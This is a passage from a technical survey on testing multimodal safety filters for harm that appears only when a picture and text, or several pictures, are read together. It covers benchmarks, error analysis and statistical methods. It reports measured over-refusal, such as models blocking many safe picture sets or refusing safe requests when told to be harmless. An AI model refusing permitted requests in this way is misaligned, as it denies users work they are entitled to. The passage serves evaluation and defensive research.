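| GPT-4o | 96.5 | 54.1 | 92% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.2 | 70.9 | 80% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 94.6 | 74.6 | 82% | 19% |
| o1 | 84.9 | 70.7 | 62% | 7% |

GLM-4.1V, an open model, had the best MSTS score of all 17 models because it flagged almost everything. On VLSU, it barely beat the 49.4 that a classifier would score by flagging every pair. VLSU therefore appears much harder than MSTS largely because only VLSU's score counts false alarms.

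The overall VLSU score is also a poor measure of how well a model combines inputs. Annotators rated 2,401 of the texts unsafe by themselves, and Palaskar and colleagues report that a pair with a clearly unsafe text is always unsafe. A perfect text-only filter would therefore catch 2,401 of the test's 2,689 unsafe pairs with no false alarms, for an F1 score of 94.3, higher than the human score.

The 16-point gap between GPT-5 and people could in principle come entirely from misjudged texts. The results for individual patterns are much better evidence about composed harm, even though there are few pairs.

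### Does reasoning step by step help?

Palaskar and colleagues also had five of the models describe the picture, summarise the text and its intent, analyse the two together and apply the policy, in that order, before giving a rating. The F1 scores below are for the three-class test.

| Model | Standard instructions | With the steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.8 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.3 | 51.4 |
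| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 62.2 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 63.5 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.3 | 64.3 |

The two weakest models gained about nine points, and the other three barely changed. The researchers conclude that better instructions can't replace better joint understanding. That may well be right, but these scores cover all 17 patterns, so they don't show whether the steps helped specifically with composed harm.

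Instructions had a larger effect on refusals. When Palaskar and colleagues told Gemini 1.5 Flash to be harmless, it refused 90.8% of unsafe requests, 62.4% of borderline ones and 34.7% of safe ones. When they told it to be helpful, the rates fell to 53.9%, 10.4% and 4.6%. This is much like moving a filter's threshold, because the model refused fewer requests in all three categories without clearly getting better at telling them apart. A refusal rate measured under one set of instructions therefore poorly predicts how the model would perform as a filter under another.

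### The errors with both parts judged correctly

VLSU reports that in 34% of the errors on picture-text pairs, the model had rated the picture and the text correctly when it saw them separately. Palaskar and colleagues take this as evidence that the models lack compositional reasoning.

The paper doesn't name the model behind the 34%. It is probably not GPT-4o, because the paper reports that GPT-4o got both parts wrong in 41% of its errors but describes the error types behind the 34% as balanced.

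The figure also needs a baseline, which is how often a model rates both parts correctly across all pairs. If errors on pictures and texts are independent, this can be estimated as the product of the two published accuracies. Without that assumption, it is at least their sum minus 100%.

| Model | Picture right | Text right | Both right, if independent | Both right, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
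| GPT-4o | 71.8% | 79.0% | 57% | 51% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 69.0% | 49% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.2% | 80.6% | 58% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.2% | 60.3% | 39% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 67.6% | 80.8% | 55% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.8% | 75.2% | 52% | 45% |

If a model's errors on the two parts are independent, the six models get both parts right on 39% to 58% of all pairs. Among the pairs that the unnamed model got wrong, it got both parts right on 34%. For five of the six models, even the lowest possible share across all pairs is above 34%. Correct ratings of both parts are thus less common among the errors than among pairs in general, as one would expect if misjudging a part often leads to misjudging the whole.

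If the 34% describes Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 34.6% of the pairs wrong, then errors with both parts right would make up 0.34 × 34.6% = 11.8% of all pairs. Both parts were right in 58% of pairs, so the error rate among those would be about 20%, compared with about 55% where at least one part was wrong. Getting the parts right helps a lot, but a 20% error rate still needs an explanation.

Missed composed harm can explain only some of these errors. At most 288 unsafe pairs (2,689 minus 2,401) have a text that isn't unsafe by itself, and in some of those the picture is unsafe. A model as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Pro would make about 960 such errors. Even if it missed every case of composed harm after rating both parts correctly, those cases would account for no more than 30% of the errors.

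Many of the rest are probably false alarms. Palaskar and colleagues found that the models often rated a pair too harshly if either part was unsafe, for example when someone asked a factual question about a disturbing historical picture. This is also a failure to read two inputs together, but it blocks harmless requests instead of passing harmful ones. Disagreement about the labels must play some role too. Two annotators agreed only 62% of the time on one of the most common patterns, in which a safe picture and a borderline text made a borderline pair.

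These errors could still come from weak encoders, although the researchers argue that they can't because the model had rated each part correctly. A model can rate a picture of a rooftop as safe without noticing how high it is, because "safe" is the right answer for most pictures of buildings. If it then misses the meaning of the remark about falling, the cause could be that it never recognised the height.

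### Harm spread over several pictures

Lv and colleagues tested moderation services with sets of pictures that contain no text. The harmful sets suggest something such as a drug overdose or an illegal sale. One shows scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down.

For most of these sets, the researchers had language models invent a harmful scene and divide it into several clues, and image generators drew one picture per clue. Three assistants (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) checked that each picture was harmless on its own and that the whole set was harmful, and people reviewed the sets. The collection has 1,434 harmful sets in seven categories and the same number of safe ones. The test used 287 of each.

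The moderation services accept only one picture at a time, so Lv and colleagues gave them the joined version of each set. They tested some of the assistants with both the joined version and the separate pictures. In the table, "blocked" means that a system did not let a safe set through.

| System | Separate: harmful caught | Separate: safe blocked | Joined: harmful caught | Joined: safe blocked |
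|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.08% | 32.75% | 64.11% | 9.06% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.06% | 18.82% | 71.43% | 9.76% |
| InternVL3-8B | 80.84% | 22.65% | 60.98% | 7.67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.61% | 6.27% | 58.54% | 10.10% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 5.57% | 0.70% | | |
| Tencent | | | 29.97% | 16.72% |
| Baidu | | | 21.95% | 3.48% |
| OpenAI | | | 16.38% | 3.48% |
| Alibaba | | | 10.45% | 4.88% |
| MiShield | 91.99% | 9.76% | | |

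The assistants' recall fell by 15 to 30 points when the pictures were joined, so the moderation services had a harder version of the task. Three of the four assistants also blocked fewer safe sets in that format, which suggests that their recall fell partly because they became more lenient. GPT-5.4 caught fewer harmful sets and blocked more safe ones.

Still, the format can't explain most of the gap, because the assistants caught 59% to 71% of the harmful sets when given the same joined pictures, while the services caught at most 30%.

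Llama Guard 4 had access to the separate pictures but still missed nearly 95% of the harmful sets, a larger share than any of the commercial services missed. It may be the wrong tool for this task, since Meta designed it to judge messages in a conversation and these pictures came without any text. The commercial services' fixed categories may also exclude some of the harm, such as financial crime. As with the image filters tested on TwoHamsters, low recall could come from narrow rules or missing background knowledge as well as from an inability to combine clues.

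Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest recall but passed only 67.25% of the safe sets. Lv and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to see harm everywhere, but their figures suggest that this explains only about half of the failures. Claude caught 270 harmful sets with a precision of 85.17%, so it must have flagged about 317 sets in total, of which 47 were safe. It failed to pass 94 safe sets, so unless the published precision is wrong, the other 47 presumably received no usable verdict, perhaps because Claude refused or didn't finish its answer.

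The false positive rate would be 33% if an operator treated those 47 as blocked and 16% if the operator let them through. Ordinary classifiers avoid this problem because they always return a score.

The results for the three largest assistants are probably somewhat too good, because all three helped to label the data. Lv and colleagues accepted an automatic label only when all three agreed, so each had already judged those sets correctly at least once. People labelled the rest. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which would presumably do better than the versions in the table.

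### A detector trained on sets of pictures

Lv and colleagues trained a detector for this task, MiShield, from Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open vision-language model. Before this training, the model caught 44.95% of the harmful sets and wrongly blocked 3.83% of the safe ones. Afterward, it caught 91.99% and wrongly blocked 9.76%, so the original model's low recall was not a limit of its design.

Each training example contains a label and a short explanation. A larger model listed three to five important things in each picture, such as objects, people and gestures. It then described how things in different pictures were related and explained why the whole set was safe or harmful. The researchers compressed this into three sentences and trained MiShield to write them before the label.

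It is hard to tell whether the explanations matter. Lv and colleagues report that accuracy falls from 91.11% to 87.97% without the sentence that lists what is in the pictures, and by about one point or less without either of the other two sentences. But they say this experiment used a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, while the 91.11% is the 8B version's score. They report 87.63% elsewhere for the complete method on the 4B model. If the shortened explanations were really tested on that model, all of them scored higher than the full explanation.

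Lv and colleagues trained and tested MiShield on picture sets from the same collection, so some of its success may come from familiar scenes and picture styles. They partly address this by withholding whole categories of harm from training. MiShield still had the best accuracy on those categories, although Claude Opus 4.6 had a better F1 score for harmful sets. On UnsafeBench, which uses single pictures, MiShield scored 77.86%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 76.34%, so training on sets apparently didn't ruin its ability to judge pictures individually.

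Its remaining errors include both false alarms and missed harm. It sometimes took innocent but suspicious-looking objects together as signs of smuggling or explosives. In other cases, it judged a harmful set innocent, such as when it took pills beside a digital scale for sweets and their packaging. GPT-5.4 raised a false alarm over pictures of collectible tickets, cash and handwritten notes, which it took for an illegal deal although they were consistent with a hobbyist's trade.

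### Guards that read more kinds of input

Several 2026 tests cover this problem in sound and video. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for generators that turn mixed inputs into video with sound, separates composed harm from "diluted" harm, where one input is harmful and the others are harmless. For composed harm, a guard should give the combination a higher risk score than any single input. For diluted harm, the harmless inputs should not lower the score much. If the inputs are harmless both separately and together, the score should not rise without good reason.

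The benchmark showed persistent difficulties with both kinds of harm. A guard that averages the scores of its inputs would miss both. In the composed case, two inputs with a risk of 0.2 would average 0.2 however dangerous they were together. In the diluted case, one input at 0.9 with two at 0.1 would average only 0.37. Taking the highest score instead would fix the diluted case but not the composed one.

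Guards can also flag harmless requests because their wording resembles an attack. *Omni-UBench* (2026) paired harmless pictures, sound or video with harmless instructions worded like known attacks. On these inputs, the general-purpose models Gemini 2.5 Flash and MiMo-V2.5 had false positive rates of 37% and 15%, respectively. False positives were particularly common when the input combined text with something visual.

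The benchmark's second check replaced all the harmful content with meaningless filler. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small model, still flagged 99% of the text-image pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and MiMo-V2.5 flagged almost none. High recall on a test with only harmful inputs would therefore be very weak evidence that the small model can detect harm, since it apparently flags pairs like these whether or not they are harmful.

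In *Compositional Unalignment*, a 2026 audit of assistants, Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on just 1,400 made-up examples. Half were harmless requests, and half were requests whose harm appeared only when the inputs were read together. The model's share of safe answers on the SIUO benchmark rose from 26.3% to 69.5%, while it refused 7.0% of harmless requests. A far more resource-intensive training method had reached 61.1% and refused 42.3%. The researchers found that a model could score well and still have fragile safeguards, so a benchmark result doesn't establish that an assistant will stay safe under pressure.

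They also found that recognising composed harm and refusing it are partly separate inside these models. Simple measurements of the trained model's internal activity distinguished composed harm from harmless requests with an AUC of up to 0.99. The test used only 80 examples, and randomly chosen measurements averaged 0.68, so some of the difference was easy to detect. Because a filter only has to recognise harm, one that reads a model's internal activity might catch cases where the same model, acting as an assistant, would have given a dangerous answer.

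## How can a failure of composition be told apart from other misses?

When a filter passes a picture of a syringe with white powder, researchers have to rule out at least six other explanations before they can attribute the miss to composition. They can test for each one with a fairly simple control.

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The rules don't cover the harm | Give the filter the written rule, and test explicit harm from the same category |
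| The filter didn't recognise one of the parts | Ask a yes-or-no question about each part |
| The filter lacks the cultural knowledge | State the association in words, for harmful and harmless items alike |
| The threshold is too high | Compare the scores at every threshold |
| The generator never drew the combination | Count only pictures that people confirm show both parts |
| People dispute the label | Have several people label each item independently, and keep the ones they agree on |

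*SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar et al., 2025) controlled for the rules by giving eight vision-language models each picture together with the policy that determined its label. The best model still classified only 73.0% of the pictures correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, so gaps in the rules can't explain most of the errors. A filter with fixed categories can't take a policy as input, so the only control is to test it on explicit examples of the same harm. If it also misses open drug use, for example, it probably doesn't cover drugs at all.

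Asking a plain question, such as whether the picture contains a syringe, is a better test of whether the filter recognises one part than a verdict of "safe", which it could also give to a part it didn't recognise. A vision-language model can answer the question directly. For a filter built on CLIP, a linear probe can test whether the embedding contains the answer.

Missing knowledge is harder to control for. *Unveiling Covert Toxicity in Multimodal Data via Toxicity Association Graphs* compares detectors that receive only an image and its text with detectors that receive a graph of associations, which might link white flour to cocaine. The paper reports better detection with the graphs, which suggests that missing associations were part of the problem. But a graph that ends in "cocaine" also reveals the answer. With up to six associations per concept and four levels, a graph can reach hundreds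 of concepts, some of which could be alarming even for an ordinary kitchen scene. Harmless items therefore need the same kind of hint. If the filter then flags the kitchen scene too, the hint has only made it more likely to flag content in general.

To test whether a badly chosen threshold explained the misses, Helbling and colleagues compared recall with the false positive rate across thresholds for four open models. Their pictures were generally harder to classify than ordinary ones whatever the threshold, so the choice of threshold wasn't the main cause. Cases where the combination is absent are easy to exclude, as TwoHamsters does with its conditional defence rate.

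Disputed labels may be less of a problem for composed harm than one might expect. Palaskar and colleagues report that in VLSU, two annotators agreed 82.5% of the time when a safe picture and a safe text were unsafe together. They agreed only 64.5% of the time when the text was unsafe by itself, and 54.1% when two borderline parts were unsafe together. However, the 82.5% figure is probably based on only about 40 items.

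### Contrast sets

The best way to apply several of these controls at once is to change one thing in an item and keep the rest the same. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommended this for language tests in general. A test's creators edit some of its items slightly, usually so that the correct answer changes. A model gets credit for "contrast consistency" only if it answers every version of an item correctly. On ten existing datasets, models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the original tests.

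The editors should not check which versions a model gets wrong while they work, because the set would then reflect that model's quirks. Gardner and colleagues also point out that contrast sets can reveal a failure but can't confirm success, since nobody can label every possible variation of an item.

Helbling and colleagues applied a similar idea to image safety. They took unsafe pictures from the LlavaGuard dataset, had GPT-4o write an instruction for removing the unsafe content, and had an image editor carry it out. This produced 1,510 pairs. Since half of the pictures are unsafe, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of safe pictures that pass. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 63.1% and a recall of 39.2%, which implies that it passed 87.0% of the safe pictures, a false positive rate of 13.0%.

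These figures also limit the share of pairs a model could have got completely right. For GPT-4o, that share is at most its recall of 39.2% and at least 39.2 + 87.0 − 100 = 26.2%.

| Model | Recall | False positive rate (derived) | Pairs with both right (derived range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 64% | 18% | 46–64% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 13% | 26–39% |
| InternVL3, 14B | 21% | 5% | 16–21% |

By far the most common error was to call both pictures in a pair safe. But these pairs mostly test explicit harm, because the edit typically removes one offending thing, such as blood or a weapon. A classifier could tell the two pictures apart by detecting individual concepts, without considering how they combine. The pairs would be more useful as the explicit half of a test of composition.

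*From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues, 2026) introduced SSU-Bench, a dataset that tests something closer to composed harm. In 57 of its pairs, the picture stays the same and one word of the question changes. With a picture of a railing at the edge of a drop, for example, it is safe to stand "behind" the railing but not "beyond" it. In another 60 pairs, the question stays the same and the picture changes, as when someone asks whether to cross at a traffic light. Two annotators independently judged every part and every combination, and the researchers kept a pair only if both agreed that the parts were harmless and that the two combinations had opposite labels.

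Only 14 of the 60 picture pairs are identical outside the region that was supposed to change, so a model could sometimes react to an accidental difference. The dataset is also small. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) is much larger, with 10,115 pairs that have the same question but different pictures and safety labels, though it is meant for training rather than testing.

### A test with four versions of each item

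The design below combines these published tests. It starts with a written rule and two parts that the rule permits separately. Each part also needs a neutral substitute, so here a measuring cup replaces the syringe and a bandage replaces the powder.

| | White powder | Bandage |
|---|---|---|
| Syringe | harmful (suggests drug use) | harmless |
| Measuring cup | harmless | harmless |

Zhang and colleagues' sets of three prompts roughly cover three of these four versions. They lack the version with neither part, and their single-concept prompts may describe quite different scenes. A better method is to make the picture with both parts first, then replace one part at a time with an image editor so that the background, lighting and style stay the same.

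Producing usable edits takes many attempts. Helbling and colleagues checked each edited picture with about five yes-or-no questions, some on what should have changed and some on what shouldn't. About 72% of the edits failed that check, and people rejected 23% of those that passed, which left about 22% usable (0.28 × 0.77). At that rate, the three edits for one set of four pictures would take about 14 attempts.

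People then label the parts and the whole independently, as in VLSU, and those who judge a part shouldn't see the combination. A moderation service is a poor substitute for human labels because it can give a low score to a harmful part that it fails to recognise. The paper on toxicity association graphs uses low scores from OpenAI's service (on average 0.0029 for pictures and 0.000118 for texts) to confirm that its parts are harmless, but those scores show only that one filter would pass them.

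If the filter reads both a picture and a text, researchers should also check that neither reveals the answer on its own. *VLSBench* (2024) shows that simple training on text alone was enough to make models do well on several popular tests of multimodal safety.

Each set also needs an explicit case from the same harm category, such as a picture that openly shows illegal drug use. The explicit case should resemble the composed picture in style, clutter and the size of the important objects. Otherwise it may just be easier to see.

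The four versions test association, and a bag-of-concepts classifier could label all of them correctly. To test binding, researchers need another version with the same parts in a different arrangement and the opposite label, such as the same scene with the drinks swapped so that the child has the juice and the adult has the wine.

### The gap between explicit and composed harm

The simplest measure is recall on explicit harm minus recall on composed harm, at the same threshold. The numbers in the examples for this measure and the next two are invented unless a source is named.

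Suppose a filter catches 180 of 200 explicit cases (90%) and 100 of 200 composed ones (50%), a recall gap of 40 points. If it caught only 100 of each, the gap would be zero, and narrow rules or a high threshold would be more likely explanations for the misses than composition.

The gap depends on the threshold. Lowering the threshold until the filter catches 198 explicit cases and 180 composed ones shrinks the gap to 9 points without making the filter any better at recognizing harmful combinations. The filter probably also flags many more harmless pictures. Researchers should therefore choose the threshold in advance, perhaps the one at which the filter flags 5% of the harmless versions, and also report the gap at a few others.

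A large gap could still come from missing knowledge, because a classifier can recognise open drug use without knowing that a syringe and powder together suggest it. Repeating the test with that association stated in words would help separate missing knowledge from a failure of composition. If the gap then fell from 40 points to 5 and the false positive rate stayed the same, missing knowledge would explain most of the gap.

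### Matched pairs with both members right

The next measure is the share of matched pairs in which the filter flags the harmful member and passes the harmless one. Suppose it gives these results on 100 pairs:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both right | 40 |
| Both flagged | 30 |
| Both passed | 20 |
| Both wrong | 10 |

Recall is 70% (40 + 30) and the false positive rate is 40% (30 + 10), which gives an accuracy of 65%. But the filter separates only 40% of the pairs correctly.

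A filter that randomly flags a share q of all pictures gets q(1 − q) of the pairs right, which is 25% if q is 50% but only 9% if q is 10%. The fairest baseline is therefore random flagging at the filter's own rate. GPT-4o flagged about 26% of the pictures in SafetyPairs. Random flagging at that rate would get about 19% of the pairs right, while GPT-4o got 26% to 39% right.

The type of error also helps identify the cause. As with the swapped glasses, flagging both pictures is fairly good evidence of a binding failure, provided that the pictures contain the same parts and the rules clearly permit the harmless one. Passing both is consistent with almost any of the rival explanations.

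### The interaction score

Neither of these measures reveals whether a filter treats a combination as more than the sum of its parts. For that, researchers can compare its scores on all four versions. Write s for the score, a and b for the two parts, and n for a neutral substitute:

interaction = s(a, b) − s(a, n) − s(n, b) + s(n, n)

For an additive filter, s(a, b) = f(a) + g(b), so the interaction is

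[f(a) + g(b)] − [f(a) + g(n)] − [f(n) + g(b)] + [f(n) + g(n)] = 0

The three invented filters below flag any picture with a score above 0. The scores are log-odds, which can be any number, and each filter would convert them to probabilities at the end.

| Filter | Syringe and powder | Syringe only | Powder only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2 | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| B | 2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | 4 |
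| C | −1 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 3 |

Filter A only adds up its inputs' separate contributions, yet it gets all four versions right. Hessel and Lee found that an additive model can fit 14 of the 16 possible rules for two yes-or-no inputs. The two exceptions are the rule that exactly one input must be present and its opposite. "Harmful only when both are present" is one of the 14, so a perfect result on a single set of four doesn't show that a filter has learned anything about the combination.

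The calculation has to use the score from before the threshold. If each verdict counts as 1 for flagged and 0 for passed, filter A's interaction becomes 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, even though the filter only adds. Using probabilities causes a smaller error. Filter A's log-odds convert to 0.73, 0.12, 0.27 and 0.02, which give an interaction of 0.36.

With a vision-language model, researchers can get the log-odds by subtracting the model's raw score for the answer "safe" from its raw score for "unsafe". Helbling et al. and Dehghan Tarzjani et al. both use a similar method to get verdicts from two answer words. Researchers can't do this calculation with a commercial service that returns only a verdict.

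An interaction above zero doesn't prove that a filter classifies correctly. Filter C has a clear positive interaction but still passes the harmful picture. Another filter might react to any unusual combination and give a syringe with a slot machine as large an interaction as a syringe with powder. Researchers should therefore run the same calculation on equally unusual but harmless combinations. Examining a model's internal state may not show whether its verdict is correct either, since Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found that a simple readout of that state predicted the model's own verdict, mistakes included, better than it predicted the correct label.

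### Removing the interactions

A non-zero interaction may also make no difference to the verdicts. Hessel and Lee's method, called EMAP, tests this by finding the additive model closest to a trained one and comparing their accuracy. It runs the trained model on every text with every picture, including combinations that don't occur in the test. The additive prediction for a text and a picture is then

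average score for the text + average score for the picture − overall average

The same calculation works for two objects in one picture. For filter B, the average score is −0.5 for the syringe and −0.5 for the powder, and the overall average is −2. The additive prediction for the two together is −0.5 − 0.5 + 2 = 1; the original score was 2. The other three predictions are −2, −2 and −5. All four verdicts stay the same, so filter B would get this item right even without its interaction.

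Removing the interactions greatly reduces accuracy on tests that need both inputs. Hessel and Lee tried this with LXMERT, a model that answers questions about pictures. Its accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA, two datasets balanced so that the question alone wouldn't reveal the answer. On ordinary tasks without such balancing, the loss was usually negligible.

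A safety test should therefore include harmful pairs that share parts with harmless ones, as in the earlier set with the syringe, powder, child and slot machine. No additive filter can classify every pair in that set correctly. Hessel and Lee's method requires many filter runs, since 500 texts and 500 pictures make 250,000 combinations, but these can be automated.

### How many concept pairs a test needs

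Large numbers of prompts can make a test look much more precise than it is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of a share p based on n independent items:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For a recall of 50% measured on 500 independent items, the standard error is 2.2 points, so the interval extends about 4.4 points on either side.

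Prompts about the same concept pair are not independent. If a filter does not associate a mosque with a pig, it will probably miss most pictures of that pair. In the extreme case, where the filter catches either all or none of the pictures for each pair, Miller's analysis treats each pair as a single observation. A test with 51 pairs then has a confidence interval of about 14 percentage points either way, however many pictures it contains.

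Most tests should fall somewhere in between. If each pair has m items and the results within a pair have a correlation of r, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)r). The table applies this formula to a recall of 50% and the 5,851 unsafe pair prompts in TwoHamsters, assuming for simplicity that every pair has the same number of prompts.

| Items | Concept pairs | Interval, r = 0 | Interval, r = 0.3 | Interval, r = 1 |
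|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 51 | ±4.4 | ±8.4 | ±13.7 |
| 5,851 | 51 | ±1.3 | ±7.6 | ±13.7 |
| 500 | 500 | ±4.4 | ±4.4 | ±4.4 |

If results for prompts from the same pair have a correlation of 0.3, writing more than ten times as many prompts for the same 51 pairs narrows the interval by less than one percentage point. Using 500 different pairs with one prompt each nearly halves the interval. In the worst case, an interval of 5 points either way requires about 384 pairs.

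Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the corrected one was about three times as large. *evalci* (2026) introduces a Python library that computes such intervals.

The gap between explicit and composed recall is even less precise, because it combines two uncertain numbers. With 51 concept pairs and 51 independent groups of explicit cases, the interval for the gap is about 19 points either way in the worst case, when both recalls are near 50%. A gap of 40 points would still be convincing, but one of 10 points could easily be chance.

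Researchers who train a filter on such combinations must hold out whole concept pairs for testing, not just individual pictures, because the filters fine-tuned on TwoHamsters had clearly lower recall on new pairs. They must also keep all versions of an item on the same side of the train-test split. If they trained the filter on the measuring cup with powder and tested it on the same scene with a syringe, it could have learned that this particular kitchen is harmless, and a miss would be weak evidence of how it handles syringes with powder.

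## How could one show that a filter inherits its encoder's failure?

The most convincing test is to change only the encoder and see whether the filter's errors change too. No published study appears to have done this for binding or negation in a safety filter, or even to have run encoder tests and safety tests on the same filter. Researchers have tried parts of the method on vision-language models, and their results give good reason not to assume that a filter inherits its encoder's failures.

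### Why similar error rates prove little

Suppose CLIP and a filter built on it each get 60% of swapped scenes right. They could still fail on different scenes or for different reasons. CLIP might lose the binding when it compares a picture with a caption, while the filter's training might never have required binding.

Correlations across types of task have a similar problem. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) found that models built on CLIP, such as LLaVA 1.5, tended to do badly on the same visual patterns as CLIP. *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models* (2023) found that CLIP as a whole did badly on the kinds of caption that its text encoder represented poorly. Both results are consistent with inheritance, but they could also arise because some inputs are hard for any model.

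In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) searched for pairs of captions that differ in meaning but have nearly the same CLIP embedding. A language model then described the patterns in these pairs, which included negation and spatial relations, and wrote new pairs. Image generators drew at least one wrong picture for 80% of the new pairs, compared with about 20% for pairs made without the search.

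That is weaker evidence of inheritance than it looks. The generators probably all used CLIP, but when the researchers gave 27 of their captions to two generators with other text encoders, about 70% still failed. Although the 27 were probably unusually clear failures, since they came from the paper's own figures, most of them didn't depend on CLIP. Other failures did depend on the encoder. For example, ambiguous pronouns caused errors in a generator built on the text encoder T5 but not in one built on CLIP.

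### Do both fail on the same items?

Comparing errors item by item is better than comparing rates, but two accurate classifiers will agree on most items anyway. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) corrects for this with a measure called error consistency:

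κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

κ is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) warns that κ can't be high when the two accuracies differ a lot. For example, if a filter is right on 90% of items and its encoder on 60%, the agreement expected by chance is 58% and the highest possible agreement is 70%. κ then can't exceed (0.70 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.29, even if the encoder fails on every item that the filter gets wrong.

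The correction accounts for overall accuracy but not for the difficulty of each example, so two unrelated models may both miss a tiny glass in a dark corner. Results from Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues give a rough idea of how much difficulty matters. On the 57 SSU-Bench pairs that change one word of the question, Qwen2.5-VL-32B classified both versions correctly for 43 pairs and Gemma-3-12B for 30. Both models were correct on 27 of the same pairs, compared with 22.6 expected if their errors were independent. This gives a κ of about 0.32, even though the models have different image encoders and language models from different families.

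A κ of 0.3 between a filter and its encoder would mean very little by itself. It would suggest a shared cause only to the extent that it exceeded the κ between the same filter and an unrelated encoder of similar accuracy.

Helbling and colleagues came closest to testing a guard against its own encoder. They used the CLIP image encoder inside LLaVA 1.5 to measure how similar the two pictures in each SafetyPairs pair were. LLaVA 1.5, acting as a guard, made more errors on the more similar pairs, as we would expect if it inherited CLIP's failures. But very similar pictures probably also differ in smaller details, which would make them harder for any filter. The study lacks a control that tests whether CLIP's similarities predict the errors of guards with other encoders equally well.

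Their overall scores are also hard to explain by simple inheritance. The SafetyPairs pictures were much closer together in CLIP's space than the most similar safe and unsafe pictures in the LlavaGuard dataset. Yet LLaVA 1.5's accuracy was almost the same on both datasets (67.1% and 67.3%), while the other seven models scored 2.3 to 5.0 points lower on SafetyPairs.

### Replacing the encoder

In a replacement test, a developer trains the same classifier on the same labelled pictures twice, using a different encoder each time. Suppose that, at the same false positive rate, the second encoder raises recall on composed harm from 50% to 75% but recall on explicit harm only from 90% to 92%. The 23-point difference between these gains would be good evidence that the first encoder was limiting the filter's recall on composed harm. If both recalls rose equally, the second encoder might be better in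 general. If neither changed, the failure could come from the classifier, its training data or its rules, or both encoders could have the same weakness.

Researchers have swapped the image encoders in vision-language models to test spatial reasoning and counting. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced CLIP with AIMv2 in LLaVA, and the score on a counting test rose from 0.468 to 0.739. In *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch* (2026), AIMv2 also gave the most consistent gains over CLIP, while SigLIP improved scores on only some tests.

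Two safety studies already have much of the set-up needed, but neither tests binding. Helbling and colleagues trained linear probes as small guards on four image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP, InternViT and DINOv2) and tested them on ordinary LlavaGuard pictures. *InGuard* (2026) trains a small prompt filter on the embeddings from an image generator's own text encoder and covers five generators, but its labels are for pornography, gore and intellectual property.

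Encoders from different developers differ in many ways besides binding, so a cleaner comparison would use NegCLIP and a copy of CLIP that had the same extra training without the swapped captions. NegationCLIP would not be useful for testing an image filter, because its developers retrained only the text encoder.

Damaging the encoder is a less precise version of the same test. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) compressed the image encoder and the layers that connect it to the language model. They report that pruning, which removes some of the weights, sharply reduced genuine refusals of harmful requests. But pruning half the weights also lowered LLaVA's scores on ordinary picture questions by 6 to 8 points, so this is weak evidence about any specific failure.

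The reverse experiment keeps the encoder and replaces whatever uses its output. Li, Koh and Du (2024) did this in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, using pairs of What'sUp photographs that show the same two objects with left and right swapped. A model must match both photographs to the right captions, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

| What uses the frozen CLIP image encoder | Left/right pairs correct |
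|---|---|
| CLIP's comparison with captions | 1.9% |
| The same, after extra training on LLaVA's data | 1.9% |
| Comparison using patches and their positions | 22.3% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 93.2% |
| LLaVA 1.5, retrained by the researchers | 68.9% |
| The same, with only one embedding for the whole picture | 8.7% |

CLIP fails almost completely, but LLaVA 1.5 succeeds with the same image encoder. So a filter built on CLIP doesn't necessarily inherit CLIP's failure. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* that the language model can largely make up for visual features that contain less context.

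The last row suggests that filters like Q16 and MultiHeaded, which also use one embedding per picture, may have a problem with positions even with a powerful model on top. It doesn't prove that the embedding lacks the information, since Koishigarina and colleagues recovered some of it from single embeddings with a trained linear layer.

### Probing the filter's own features

A linear probe can test whether the features a filter receives contain the relevant binding. Researchers should test the probe on a combination absent from its training data, such as a child with wine, and compare the result with the filter's.

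| Probe | Filter | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | No failure to explain on these items |
| Succeeds | Fails | The classifier, its training or its rules are at fault |
| Fails | Fails | The encoder is a suspect, but a better probe might succeed |
| Fails | Succeeds | The probe is too weak, or the filter uses a shortcut |

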